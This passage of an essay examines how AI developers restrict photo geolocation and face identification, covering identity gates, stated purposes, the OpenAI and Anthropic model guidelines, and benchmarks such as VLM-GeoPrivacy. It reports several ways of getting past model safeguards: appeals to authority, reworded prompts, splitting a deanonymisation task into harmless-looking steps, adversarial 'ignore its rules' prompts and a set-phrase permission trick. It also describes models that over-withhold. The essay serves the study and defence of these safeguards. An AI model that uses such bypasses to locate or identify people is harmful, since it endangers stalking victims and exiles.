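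GeoSpy, an AI tool that estimates where photos were taken, was once open to anyone. GeoSpy's *Why America’s Heroes Deserve the Most Advanced AI* (2025) says the public version peaked at 2 million free users and about 120,000 searches a day. In January 2025 a reporter asked the company about its users, some of whom had requested help with stalking particular women. According to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate*, the founder had pushed back hard against those requests, and the company closed public access after the reporter's inquiry. GeoSpy's own account doesn't mention stalking. It says the company closed access to concentrate on police and government work, where it saw the most impact.

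Both explanations could be true. Either way, the closure shut out hobbyists, journalists and stalkers alike, but by April they had an alternative, because ChatGPT users had discovered that o3 could also work out where photos were taken. Meanwhile, GeoSpy found police customers, and 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* named the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles police as the first confirmed buyers among them.

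### Did official status predict proper use?

Restricting access by who the user is does not reliably prevent misuse. In 2024 a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had used Clearview for personal searches of social media accounts. Smalley reports in *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons* that the officer had entered a real incident's case number to disguise searches for people unconnected to it. The settlement was supposed to keep officials from using Clearview for themselves, but he had a valid police login and a plausible case number, so his searches looked official.

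The department caught him because it audited the software while negotiating a new subscription. The log attached to his account showed far more searches than his casework could explain, and the pictures didn't look like the camera footage that officers usually upload. His status had not helped the department detect the misuse.

Officers have misused other search tools in the same way. Two in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, resigned after audits found that they had used a licence plate reader for searches unrelated to work, according to OECD's *Ohio Police Officers Resign After Misuse of AI-Powered License Plate Readers* (2026). In New Zealand, police looked into allegations that an officer had searched their database for his partner, friends, neighbours and people he saw on social media. *Police investigation into misuse of database* (2024), from the country's police oversight body, the IPCA, reports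 more than 38,500 searches in 21 months, or about 60 a day including days off, though some may have been ordinary police work.

These cases don't show that police misuse search tools more often than the public would. They don't include a rate of misuse for either group, and police misuse is easier to discover because departments keep logs. GeoSpy's public users included would-be stalkers, and Clearview's private users included a father spying on his daughter's dates, so removing users outside law enforcement probably prevented some abuse.

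Misuse by individual officers is easier to address than uses that critics object to but the agency itself has approved, as sometimes happens. In September 2025, ICE bought $3.75 million worth of Clearview's software. According to 404 Media, the stated purposes include finding victims of child sexual exploitation and investigating "assaults against law enforcement officers". Biometric Update later named Clearview as one of at least two face recognition systems that federal agents were using in Minneapolis. Agents there photographed peaceful protesters and told some that their faces would go into a database. It isn't clear which system the agents used on which people. But if an agency decides that observing its officers is suspicious, an audit for personal searches won't flag searches of the people who observe them.

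Rules about which agency may search are also easy to get around. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, avoided their cities' limits on face recognition by asking other agencies to run searches for them. A newsroom with trusted access could similarly run a search for a friend.

These restrictions have left the two sides in the dispute over masked officers with different tools. ICE can search faces with Clearview, while the volunteers trying to identify its officers rely on PimEyes and AI guesses at what is under the masks. The volunteers might well misuse a better tool, but nobody compared the two groups' records before deciding which should have one. The difference in access follows from a biometric privacy settlement that did not restrict government contracts.

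### Whom an identity gate deters

The best argument for identity gates is that they can discourage misuse without anyone having to guess a user's aims. Someone who has shown a passport knows that the developer can trace a harmful search to them. If the developer bans them, they can't simply open another account, and if someone gets hurt, the police have a name to start from. The Evansville officer lost his job because his searches could be traced to him, while a stranger asking GeoSpy to find a woman risked much less.

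But deterrence depends on somebody noticing misuse, and Evansville's audit happened only because a subscription was up for renewal. Deterrence also works better on some people than on others. A person who is curious about a neighbour may hesitate to search under their own name. The soldier's former partner, who plans to turn up at the soldier's door, may not care that a company has a copy of his passport. The security officer has even less to fear, because his own government, which would have to punish him, ordered the search.

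The strongest argument against identity gates follows from that officer's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 stalkers and ten security officers each want to find someone in order to harm them, and that two of the stalkers and eight of the officers get a credential. The gate has cut the number of people who get harmful answers from 100 to ten, but eight of those ten are security officers. If each officer searches for hundreds of people while each stalker searches for one, the gate has stopped most of the dangerous users but only a small share of the dangerous searches.

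Existing programmes give some reason to expect this pattern. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments. Anthropic asks a company's in-house testing team for proof of the company's security programme, but doesn't list that requirement for a government team. Both arrangements make sense in cybersecurity, where governments have systems to defend. In a programme for locating people, similar rules would admit a police force because of its name while a small newsroom was still collecting documents. Anthropic also reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government. That makes sense in cybersecurity too, but American reporters who investigate that government could hardly accept its help in deciding who gets a tool for locating people.

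A developer could refuse access to governments. Axios reported in April that OpenAI did not at first offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, though it was discussing access with them. A programme for accountability work could reverse Clearview's arrangement by admitting newsrooms and human rights groups and excluding police and security services. A security service could get around this by setting up a research institute and waiting a year, but that would take effort and risk exposure.

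Excluding all police would also prevent some beneficial uses. GeoSpy's founder says officers in the American Midwest used the tool and licence plate readers to rescue a trafficking victim who was livestreaming from a moving car. This is a company's story about its own product, but it is plausible, and a search like that can't wait for outside review. But police have other ways to get information, including court orders, that a freelance reporter lacks, so a developer that can't serve both safely has a reason to put the reporter first.

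A second reply is that security services don't need the developer's permission anyway. Mali's government, for instance, runs its surveillance platform on models it operates itself. If so, admitting a security service to a trusted-access programme adds less to its power than the argument above assumes. But the programme then also gives the exiled soldier less protection from the officer, and mostly protects him from people like his former partner. That protection is worth having, but it would not justify making every volunteer and exiled reporter hand over a passport before asking where a photo was taken. This supports Wybitul's case for checking credentials only where a model would otherwise refuse.

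## Restricting access by what the user says the purpose is

Users can say why they want an answer in one sentence, without showing identification. A freelance reporter who might fail every test of who counts as a journalist could give a true reason at once. A former partner trying to find someone could type the same sentence just as quickly, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give a reason that nobody can check.

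A purpose can reach the model in three ways. A user can put it in the prompt. An operator, a company that builds a product on a developer's model, can put it in standing instructions, for instance by writing that everyone using the tool works on a newspaper's investigations desk. Or a user can state it in a signed application before getting access. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes its Daybreak cybersecurity tiers this way, as tools for approved defenders in "explicitly authorized engagements". Lying in a prompt carries almost no risk, whereas lying in an application or an operator's instructions is riskier because the applicant has given a name and the operator has a contract to lose.

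### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, required them to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information was available online. For example, a user could get the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal one.

The privacy rule was at root level, the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users could override it. An operator could not switch it off by writing that its users were reporters, just as a message declaring a "special safety testing mode" was not supposed to switch off other root rules. The privacy rule was also among those for which OpenAI allowed no "good cause" exception, "even for seemingly legitimate research or analysis purposes". Read literally, this meant that a war-crimes researcher would get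 the same treatment whether or not she explained her work.

A bad reason did count, because models were supposed to refuse users who revealed an illicit aim, even if they would have given someone else the same information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb when the user asks it as a geometry question, but refuses a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy. It makes sense to treat good and bad reasons differently, because few people lie to make themselves look worse. If the former partner types that he wants to turn up at the soldier's door, a developer can believe him.

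The same edition told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent was unclear and no other rule applied, they should normally assume the best and help.

OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same, and the explanation of root rules' purpose now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information". So the ban on good-cause exceptions has probably not become much looser in practice.

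The new edition says more about context, including how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that models should keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, and should respect "contextual integrity". The term comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

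In that example, the norm protects the user's own information, but it could also protect the soldier's. A friend who shares a photo of him with other friends doesn't intend it to lead his old commanders to the house. But applying the norm would require information about where the model's answer will go, and the only source for that is what the user says.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because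 the answer could do little damage.

Stated reasons can shift this judgement in either direction. Claude may tell a user more about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people pose as doctors to get such answers. Operators can also tell Claude to trust their users more than usual. Anthropic lists privacy among many values to weigh, so a researcher's explanation can affect what Claude gives her, but this also gives the security officer a reason to invent one.

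A model may not behave as either document describes. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution.

Claims that nobody could check have greatly changed how models responded in the past. For *Call Me a Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. In some conversations, the user said that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the comparison group, the user attributed the promise to someone who knew nothing about AI. Using Ng's name raised compliance with the lidocaine request from about 5% to 95%.

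GPT-4o mini was a small model and is now old, and today's models would probably resist this trick better. The user also appealed to somebody else's authority rather than stating a purpose. Lermen and colleagues' tests of deanonymisation are more relevant. Their agents sometimes refused, but small changes to the prompt got around the refusals. The team withheld its exact prompts to prevent misuse, so it isn't clear whether the changes worked by giving a better reason or just by using vaguer wording.

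### How much a claim is worth

Illustrative numbers help explain Anthropic's exercise of imagining everyone who might send a given message. Suppose 10,000 people ask where a stranger's house is, and 2% of them mean harm. When the developer asks for their purpose, 90% of the honest users and 60% of the harmful ones say they are journalists.

| | Honest | Harmful | Chance that a user means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
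| Say they are journalists | 8,820 | 120 | 1.3% |
| Don't say so | 980 | 80 | 7.5% |
| Everyone | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% |

The claim lowers the chance of harm only from 2% to about 1.3%. Not making the claim is more informative, since it raises the chance to 7.5%. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of harm after the claim = odds before it × (share of harmful users who make it / share of honest users who make it)

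Here the odds fall by a third, because 60 divided by 90 is two thirds.

A gate that answered only users who say they are journalists would have a false refusal rate of 10% and a harmful answer rate of 60%. These add up to 0.70, which is better than a coin toss's 1 but worse than the hypothetical credential check's 0.55. The gate would turn away 980 honest users to stop 80 harmful ones, or about 12 honest users for each harmful user stopped.

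Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm one bad answer does. Let *R* be the number of useful answers whose combined benefit equals the harm from one bad answer. A developer that doesn't ask for a purpose should answer everyone if *R* is below 49, because there are 49 honest users for each harmful one. There are 73.5 honest users for each harmful one among those who say they are journalists, and 12.25 among the others.

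The question therefore changes what the developer should do only if *R* is between about 12 and 74. Whatever users say, the developer should answer everyone below that range and no one above it. For most holiday beaches, *R* may well be below 12. For the soldier's street, where a bad answer could get him killed, it is surely far above 74, so in the most dangerous cases a typed reason should not change the answer.

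Even this small benefit depends on 40% of harmful users not claiming to be journalists, and that share will fall because a refused user can open a new chat and try a better reason. Once 90% of harmful users make the claim, the chance of harm after hearing it is back to 2%, so the claim no longer helps to tell harmful users from honest ones. If all of them make it, the chance rises to 2.2%, and the claim becomes slight evidence of harm. The gate then lets through every harmful user while still refusing a tenth of the honest ones. Its error rates add up to 1.1, which is worse than the total of 1 from flipping a coin.

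Honest users have less reason to adapt their requests after a refusal. A volunteer who admits to being curious may give up. A woman who wants to know whether her violent ex-husband has moved nearby may also give up because she would rather not explain her situation to a chatbot. A determined stalker is more likely to keep rewording his request until it works.

### When no purpose is visible

All of this assumes the developer can tell when somebody is trying to find a person. But an attacker can split deanonymisation into summarising, searching and ranking, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect and block an attack made of such ordinary steps. Recruiters also rank candidates against a description, and community managers summarise members' posts.

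A user who splits the task into steps doesn't have to lie at any of them. Someone who asks for a summary of some posts does want a summary. The aim of identifying the writer may appear only in the program that connects the steps, which can run on the user's own computer. A developer that asked for the purpose of each request could therefore get true answers without learning that the user wants to identify the writer.

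OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule would have permitted some of these steps. It let models transform or analyse material that users supplied, including by summarising or classifying it, even if it contained private details. OpenAI's example was turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that users who already have the material gain little from having it rearranged.

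That is reasonable for one directory, but deanonymisation works by combining things the attacker can already read, so the rearranging itself causes the harm. OpenAI did tell models not to fill in missing parts of disallowed content, and it left other systems to handle unusual activity because a model often has too little context to judge. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition adds that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This restricts what an agent does with its own helpers, but not a user who splits up the task before giving any of it to the model.

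An attacker may not need to split up the task. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Anthropic's interviews with scientists, in which a researcher named Li got past safeguards by breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks and identified six of 24 people. Lermen and colleagues gave their own agent the whole task at once, and it identified nine of 33. The two attacks used different agents and samples, so the results don't show that splitting was useless, only that safeguards didn't make it necessary.

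If developers blocked requests that openly state a harmful purpose, splitting the task into smaller requests to avoid the block would still take some skill. A security service has programmers who could do this, but the former partner probably doesn't, and he may well ask plainly for what he wants. Blocking requests with an obvious purpose would therefore work better against people like him than against security services.

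Photo requests pose a different problem because they can't be split up. The entire request is "Where is this?", which someone sorting old holiday pictures would also type.

### PimEyes and its terms of use

PimEyes, the face search engine that ICE List's volunteers use, has relied for years on what users say their purpose is. Its terms let people search for their own face or the face of someone who has consented. In 2022 its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Kashmir Hill of The New York Times that he relied on users to behave ethically. For *A Face Search Engine Anyone Can Use Is Alarmingly Accurate*, Hill searched for a dozen colleagues, with their consent, and PimEyes found photos of all of them. It had no control that would have stopped her from searching for them without their consent.

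The terms don't restrain ICE List, since the masked officers have not consented. Careful journalists also break the rule. In 2023 Michael Colborne of Bellingcat helped a German podcast look for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the militant group Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about three decades. He ran old photos of her through PimEyes and found pictures of a woman at a capoeira club in Berlin. Police arrested Klette in the city in February 2024, although they credited a separate tip.

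If PimEyes had enforced its terms, it would have blocked this search along with stalkers' searches. It is also unclear how many searches break the rule, because an uploaded photo doesn't show whether the uploader is the person in it.

This purpose would be unusually easy to check. A company could confirm that people were searching for themselves by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the face in the search. PimEyes has not made searchers prove who they are, though it has asked for a scan of an identity document from people who want their faces removed from its results.

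PimEyes stopped relying on its users' word for searches for children. In October 2023 it began blocking searches for minors with software that estimates age from the picture. Gobronidze told Hill that the company had already banned more than 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for children, so banning accounts was evidently not enough.

### Journalism without a licence

European data protection law also distinguishes journalists from other people who collect personal information, mainly by their purpose. Article 85 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and, where necessary, to exempt work done for journalistic purposes from many of the usual duties, such as telling people that you hold data about them. The regulation's preamble calls for a broad reading of "journalism". National exemptions vary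 in scope, but the GDPR itself doesn't require people to have a press card or an employer to qualify.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, both under the similar law that the GDPR replaced, show how broad the idea of journalism is. In *Satamedia* (2008), one Finnish company published the incomes of about 1.2 million people, taken from public tax records, and another let customers look individuals up by text message for a fee. The Court held that this could count as journalism if the sole object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. It didn't matter that the companies made a profit or used text messages.

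In *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man filmed police officers while he was giving a statement at their station, and put the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose conduct he considered unlawful. The EU Court of Justice held that he could qualify for the journalism exemption in data protection law without being a professional journalist. It added that not everything people post online is journalism, and told the Latvian court to decide whether disclosing information to the public was his only aim.

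The freelance reporter would easily pass this test, and the former partner would fail it because he plans to tell nobody. But if the test applied in the United States, it would give odd results for the volunteers who searched for suspects there. The Sedition Hunters were more careful than the Boston crowd, but they would have a weaker claim to be doing journalism because they sent names to the FBI, whereas the Boston crowd wanted to publish theirs.

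Courts address part of this problem by considering more than purpose. In *Buivids*, the Court told judges to weigh privacy against free expression using factors such as the contribution to public debate, how well known the person is, how the publisher got the information and whether it is true. Investigators' own codes contain similar tests. The Finnish companies eventually lost on similar grounds. Finland's courts held that publishing the tax data in bulk went beyond journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that this ruling did not violate the companies' freedom of expression.

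European law can let people declare their own purpose because a regulator can later test the declaration by demanding documents, and a judge can look at what the person published. But when a model answers a prompt, the user hasn't published anything yet, and the developer may never find out what the user does with the answer.

### Reasons to ask anyway

A user's stated purpose can still be useful after a search, even if it was little help in deciding whether to allow it. The case number the Evansville officer entered made his personal searches look official, but it also left a record that auditors could compare with his casework.

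Asking users to state their purpose also makes it easier to punish misuse. A developer will find it hard to prove that someone who asked about a house meant to hurt the person living there, but may find it much easier to prove that he falsely claimed to work for a newspaper. If the developer's terms forbid false declarations, it can ban him for that alone. A ban matters to an operator with a contract or a reporter with a verified account, but hardly at all to someone who can open another free account in a minute.

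The third argument is that having to give a reason makes people stop and think. The best-known evidence for a similar effect was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found fabricated data in one of its experiments.

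Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) later provided better evidence by testing 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people playing a tax game for real money. Ten of the oaths improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The wording mattered a lot, and a box that users tick without reading would probably have less effect. The game also measured whether people cheated on a tax return, which is fairly different from whether a volunteer hesitates before looking for a stranger's name.

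Asking users for their reason is more useful when developers use it to decide how the model should help rather than whether it should. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model declines to give out a mayor's personal number but offers to help the user reach her through official channels if they explain why they want to contact her. That serves genuine constituents without giving liars anything more than an office number.

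The stated purpose could likewise determine whether the model names the street in the photo or only the country. If the former partner copies the war-crimes researcher's reason, he learns only the country. To learn the street, he has to invent a purpose that requires it, such as matching the house to a building in a satellite image, and few purposes do. He may think of one, but his more specific claim would give anyone who later reviews the account more to check.

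## Adjusting the answer to the material in the request

How much a model reveals can also depend on the photo itself, whatever reason the user gives. The model has little reason to withhold anything about a picture of the Eiffel Tower, but more reason to do so if the picture was taken through somebody's kitchen window. Research on this approach builds on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on the norms of each setting.

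### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person it is about), type of information, and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as a promise of confidentiality.

Changing one or two of these parts can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but they would mind if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Norms also apply to people in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) says that being in a public place does not imply that "anything goes", and the same reasoning covers a photo anybody can open online.

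Suppose a friend photographed the exiled soldier outside his house and sent the picture to a few other friends, one of whom posted it.

| Part | When the friend sends the photo | When a stranger asks a model where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The friend | Still the friend, who doesn't know about it |
| Recipient | A few other friends | Anyone with a copy of the photo |
| Subject | The soldier | The soldier and anyone who lives with him |
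| Type of information | How he looks, and that he is safe | Where he lives |
| Condition | That they keep it to themselves | None that the friend agreed to |

Nearly every part has changed. The friend never knowingly sent anyone an address, and the stranger gets one only because a model can work it out from the roof tiles and utility poles.

Because location comes in degrees, a norm can also determine how precise an answer should be, and not only whether the model gives one.

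An early version of this idea applied one limit to every photo. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4v, an OpenAI model, where photos were taken. They labelled how much detail each reply revealed, then tested whether other models could detect when a conversation had revealed too much. For countries and cities, models with suitable instructions did about as well as specially trained ones. Detecting replies that revealed a particular restaurant or building seemed to require special training.

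In that system, an administrator chose the limit. This may suit a company with clear privacy rules, but a "city only" limit treats a tourist's picture of a casino the same way as a close-up of a protester.

### VLM-GeoPrivacy

Several of the same researchers later made the limit depend on the photo. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLM-GeoPrivacy, a benchmark built from 1,200 real photos originally posted on Flickr and Shutterstock. The researchers chose the photos from more than 100,000 by looking for people, private spaces, sensitive events and identifying details such as licence plates.

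Human annotators first answered six questions about each photo, including whether the photographer seemed to want to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked a clue like a small street sign. They then chose how much a model should reveal:

- Withhold: no location, or nothing more precise than a continent.
- City or country.
- Exact place: a street, a named venue or coordinates.

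The guidelines, which draw on data protection and human rights law, required annotators to withhold by default for photos showing homes, children, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events or unlawful acts. Two annotators labelled the same 200 photos and agreed well on the level, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

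*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later reported that about 40% of the labels were "withhold", 20% "city or country" and 39% "exact place". Yang and colleagues asked 14 models where each photo was taken and told them to choose the appropriate level of detail. The best model, o3, matched the label 49.7% of the time. The results look poor given that a model that refused every request would match about 40% of the labels.

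The researchers also tried two ways of getting the models to reveal more. In one, the user followed a vague answer by asking which country the photo could be from, and then which specific place. In the other, the user gave the model an adversarial prompt to ignore its rules. For three of the models, the table gives the share of photos for which each revealed more than the label allowed, followed by the share for which it revealed less.

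| Model | Plain question | Follow-up questions | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% / 7.1% | 57.5% / 3.2% | 61.1% / 0.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% / 11.4% | 60.4% / 0.4% | 10.6% / 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% / 39.2% | 18.1% / 32.5% | 9.6% / 42.2% |

The follow-up questions are the most worrying because they involve no lie or trick. The former partner would probably ask them without thinking they were getting around a safeguard. Only about 60% of the photos have a label stricter than "exact place", so o3 gave too much detail for almost every photo where that was possible, even though it largely resisted the adversarial prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, often withheld detail that the annotators considered harmless.

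These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Some of the older ones also failed to detect what was in the picture, and a model can't protect a bystander it hasn't detected. When asked whether a photo contained people and whether any face was visible, GPT-5 was right 87% of the time and o3 only 59%.

But misreading the photos doesn't explain all of GPT-5's errors. When it chose among the three levels in a multiple-choice question, with a summary of the guidelines, it picked the right one for 64.7% of photos. When it answered in its own words, its replies matched the labeled level for only 45.3%. The summary must account for some of this gap, but GPT-5 also seems to have been better at judging photos than at answering questions about them.

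### Reading the level from inside the model

Chen and colleagues looked for the same gap in four small open-weight models in October 2026. Before a model writes its first word, it turns the photo and the question into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the human label from those numbers. The probe's predictions matched the labels for 54–59% of photos, while the models' own answers matched for 28–47%. Three of the four models did no better than a model that refused everything.

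This shows that the information needed for a better answer was available before the model began to write. It doesn't mean that the models had reached a conclusion about privacy and then ignored it. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled photos, and it may rely on signs of a face or a landmark, which predict the label well.

The team then built a system that uses this information in two stages. The first is a router, which places each request on a scale from permissive to restrictive. To make the scale, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each label and found a direction that leads from "exact place" through "city or country" to "withhold". A new request with hidden state *h* gets the score

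u = (h − m) · a

where *m* is the average hidden state of the photos used to build the router and *a* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Two cut-off values divide the scores into the three levels. The router chose the right level for 56–65% of photos, depending on the model.

The second stage, steering, changes the hidden state while the model writes. If the router picks "withhold", the system adds numbers that push the answer towards a typical refusal. If the router picks "exact place", the system pushes the answer towards a typical precise one. If the router picks "city or country", the system makes no change.

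The results for Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the four models, show how this compares with simpler methods. The last column gives the share of photos labelled "withhold" for which the model named at least a country.

| Method | Matched the label | Too precise | Not precise enough | Failed to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% | 82.7% |
| Privacy policy in the prompt | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% | 86.6% |
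| Fine-tuning on example answers | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Router and steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% | 54.2% |
| Router, with the level stated in words | 65.4% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 33.7% |

Writing a privacy policy into the prompt made almost no difference. Fine-tuning (training the model further) prevented most of the excessive answers but more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague. Steering kept that share low, which would suit investigators, but the model still gave a location for over half of the photos where it should have given none.

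In the test shown in the last row, the router picked the level as before, but the system told the model in words how much to reveal instead of steering it. This worked better than steering on Qwen3.5-4B but worse on the three other models. Models that follow instructions well may therefore need only the router and a written instruction. Current commercial models follow instructions far better than these small ones, so developers might get most of the benefit without changing the hidden state, but the study didn't test this.

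Even a perfect router would leave many errors. When the researchers gave the steering stage the correct level for every photo, Qwen3.5-4B was still too precise 25.7% of the time. Judging by their figures, it was too precise on about half of the "city or country" photos, probably because the system does nothing to limit the model's precision at that level.

Users can also interfere with the router, because the hidden state reflects the wording of the question as well as the photo. Under the adversarial prompt, the steered model gave too much detail for every photo where that was possible. Rebuilding the router with examples of such prompts reduced the rate of excessive answers from 60.5% to 44.9%, which is still high, and the examples came from the same attack used in the test.

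Chen and colleagues also adapted the system to the California photos from *Doxing via the Lens*, converting that study's risk categories into the three levels. The four models had chosen the correct level for 14–35% of photos, and this rose to 30–44% with the system. However, "withhold" was the correct level for 64% of the photos, so always withholding would have scored higher than all four models.

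The system did little damage to the models' other abilities. Scores on general visual tests fell by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a developer could probably run something like it on a commercial service without making the model much less useful. However, anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the system out.

### When the private scene is the evidence

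Suppose soldiers take over a family's house, beat a prisoner in the living room and film it, and the video later appears online. An investigator wants to find the house because its location could show which unit controlled the street and who might have heard the beating. Under the VLM-GeoPrivacy guidelines, either the home interior or the unlawful act would be a reason to withhold the location.

Yang and colleagues explain the default for unlawful acts by noting that a precise location can help with the "identification or incrimination" of people in the picture. That is a good reason to protect a teenager photographed smoking cannabis at a party. But the investigator is searching in order to identify and incriminate the soldiers. The same default would have applied to the execution that Bellingcat located in 2017. The default for politically sensitive events would cover much of the footage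 of protests and masked officers.

The benchmark offers almost no evidence about how models handle photos of private interiors or of risky or illegal acts. Only 0.2% of its photos, or two or three pictures, mainly show a private interior, and 2.6% show a risky or illegal act. Most of the rest are typical Flickr photos, with a stranger in the background or a friend in the foreground. An annotator can reasonably consider what the photographer of a holiday picture would have wanted. But if a soldier films a beating in a house, his wish that nobody find the house shouldn't count for much.

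Contextual integrity can handle this case because two of its five parts are the recipient and the condition under which information flows. A prosecutor who must keep the address confidential is a very different recipient from a former partner. But VLM-GeoPrivacy treats the recipient as any user of the model, including a malicious one, and Chen and colleagues set the right level by the photo rather than by how the user asks. Both benchmarks therefore label the image without accounting for who is asking or why.

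Yang and colleagues have a fair reason for this. The model often has only the photo to judge by, and a malicious user may lie about the situation. But the labels can't distinguish a correct refusal from a false one. If a model refuses to locate the beating for a war-crimes investigator, the benchmark counts the refusal as a success.

VLM-GeoPrivacy would also count some harmful answers as successes. One of its sample photos shows a person who is with the photographer and whose face is visible, at a locally recognisable place that the photo was meant to show. The annotators chose the exact location as the right answer, which is sensible for most tourists. But if the person is hiding from a violent ex-husband and a friend posted the picture, the same answer reveals to him where she has been. A model could score 100% on the benchmark and still make both kinds of error often.

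Users can also change the material. The guidelines treat an exact location as less risky if no face is clearly visible, so a stalker may get a more precise answer by cropping his victim out of a photo. A careful investigator might crop or blur the same photo to protect the person in it, and the model would then receive identical images from both users.

The middle level isn't equally safe for everyone either. It tells the former partner nothing new if he already knows which city the soldier lives in. The security officer may not know the country, so the name of a city would save him most of the work. Country and city should probably be separate levels for anyone who might be in exile, though a model can seldom tell from a photo whether someone is in exile.

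A more workable arrangement would use the photo to set a default and let reliable information about the user change it. A verified human rights group could get exact locations for footage of violence, while an anonymous user would get only the country or nothing. This would take into account who receives the answer, which the benchmarks leave out, but verifying freelancers and volunteers would still be difficult. An investigator's own test of whether the finding depends on the exact place would still matter, because even a verified user doesn't always need the street.

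### Rules about who is in the picture

Developers have also restricted answers according to the person shown, mainly by stopping models from naming people from their faces. Deccan Herald reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could identify mostly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other employees. OpenAI was reluctant to release the feature and began obscuring faces. The change disappointed a blind user, who felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

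Other companies took similar steps, though not always in every product. The Decoder reported that Google's chatbot Bard refused to comment on pictures of people, famous or not, while Google's image search tool, Lens, recognised Altman.

The rules still differed between companies in 2025. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Barack Obama in a campaign photo, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named him at once. The two models that declined did name him after receiving a new instruction that gave them permission and required them to begin their reply with a set phrase. The safeguard had evidently stopped them from giving his name but not from recognising him.

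Users will have a hard time finding out exactly what the rules are now. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and using biometrics to identify people in public spaces in real time. It also forbids compromising people's privacy, for instance by profiling them without authorisation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, a help page still current in November 2026, lists ten limitations of image input, none of which concerns naming people.

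Anthropic's developer documentation has stated that Claude refuses to name people in images. But Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which reproduces the standing instructions for Claude's apps, contains no rule about faces, so any such refusal by that model would have to come from its training or a separate filter. The instructions do tell Claude not to use a name the person hasn't given, even if it could infer one from an email address or username, because it can't verify who someone is.

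OpenAI's two specific bans allow some accountability work, such as comparing a face in last month's arrest video with a named officer's portrait, which involves neither real-time identification nor a database. The general privacy rule might still forbid the comparison, depending on whether OpenAI considers an officer's identity private when he is using force in public. If the rule always required the officer's authorisation, he could block the investigation.

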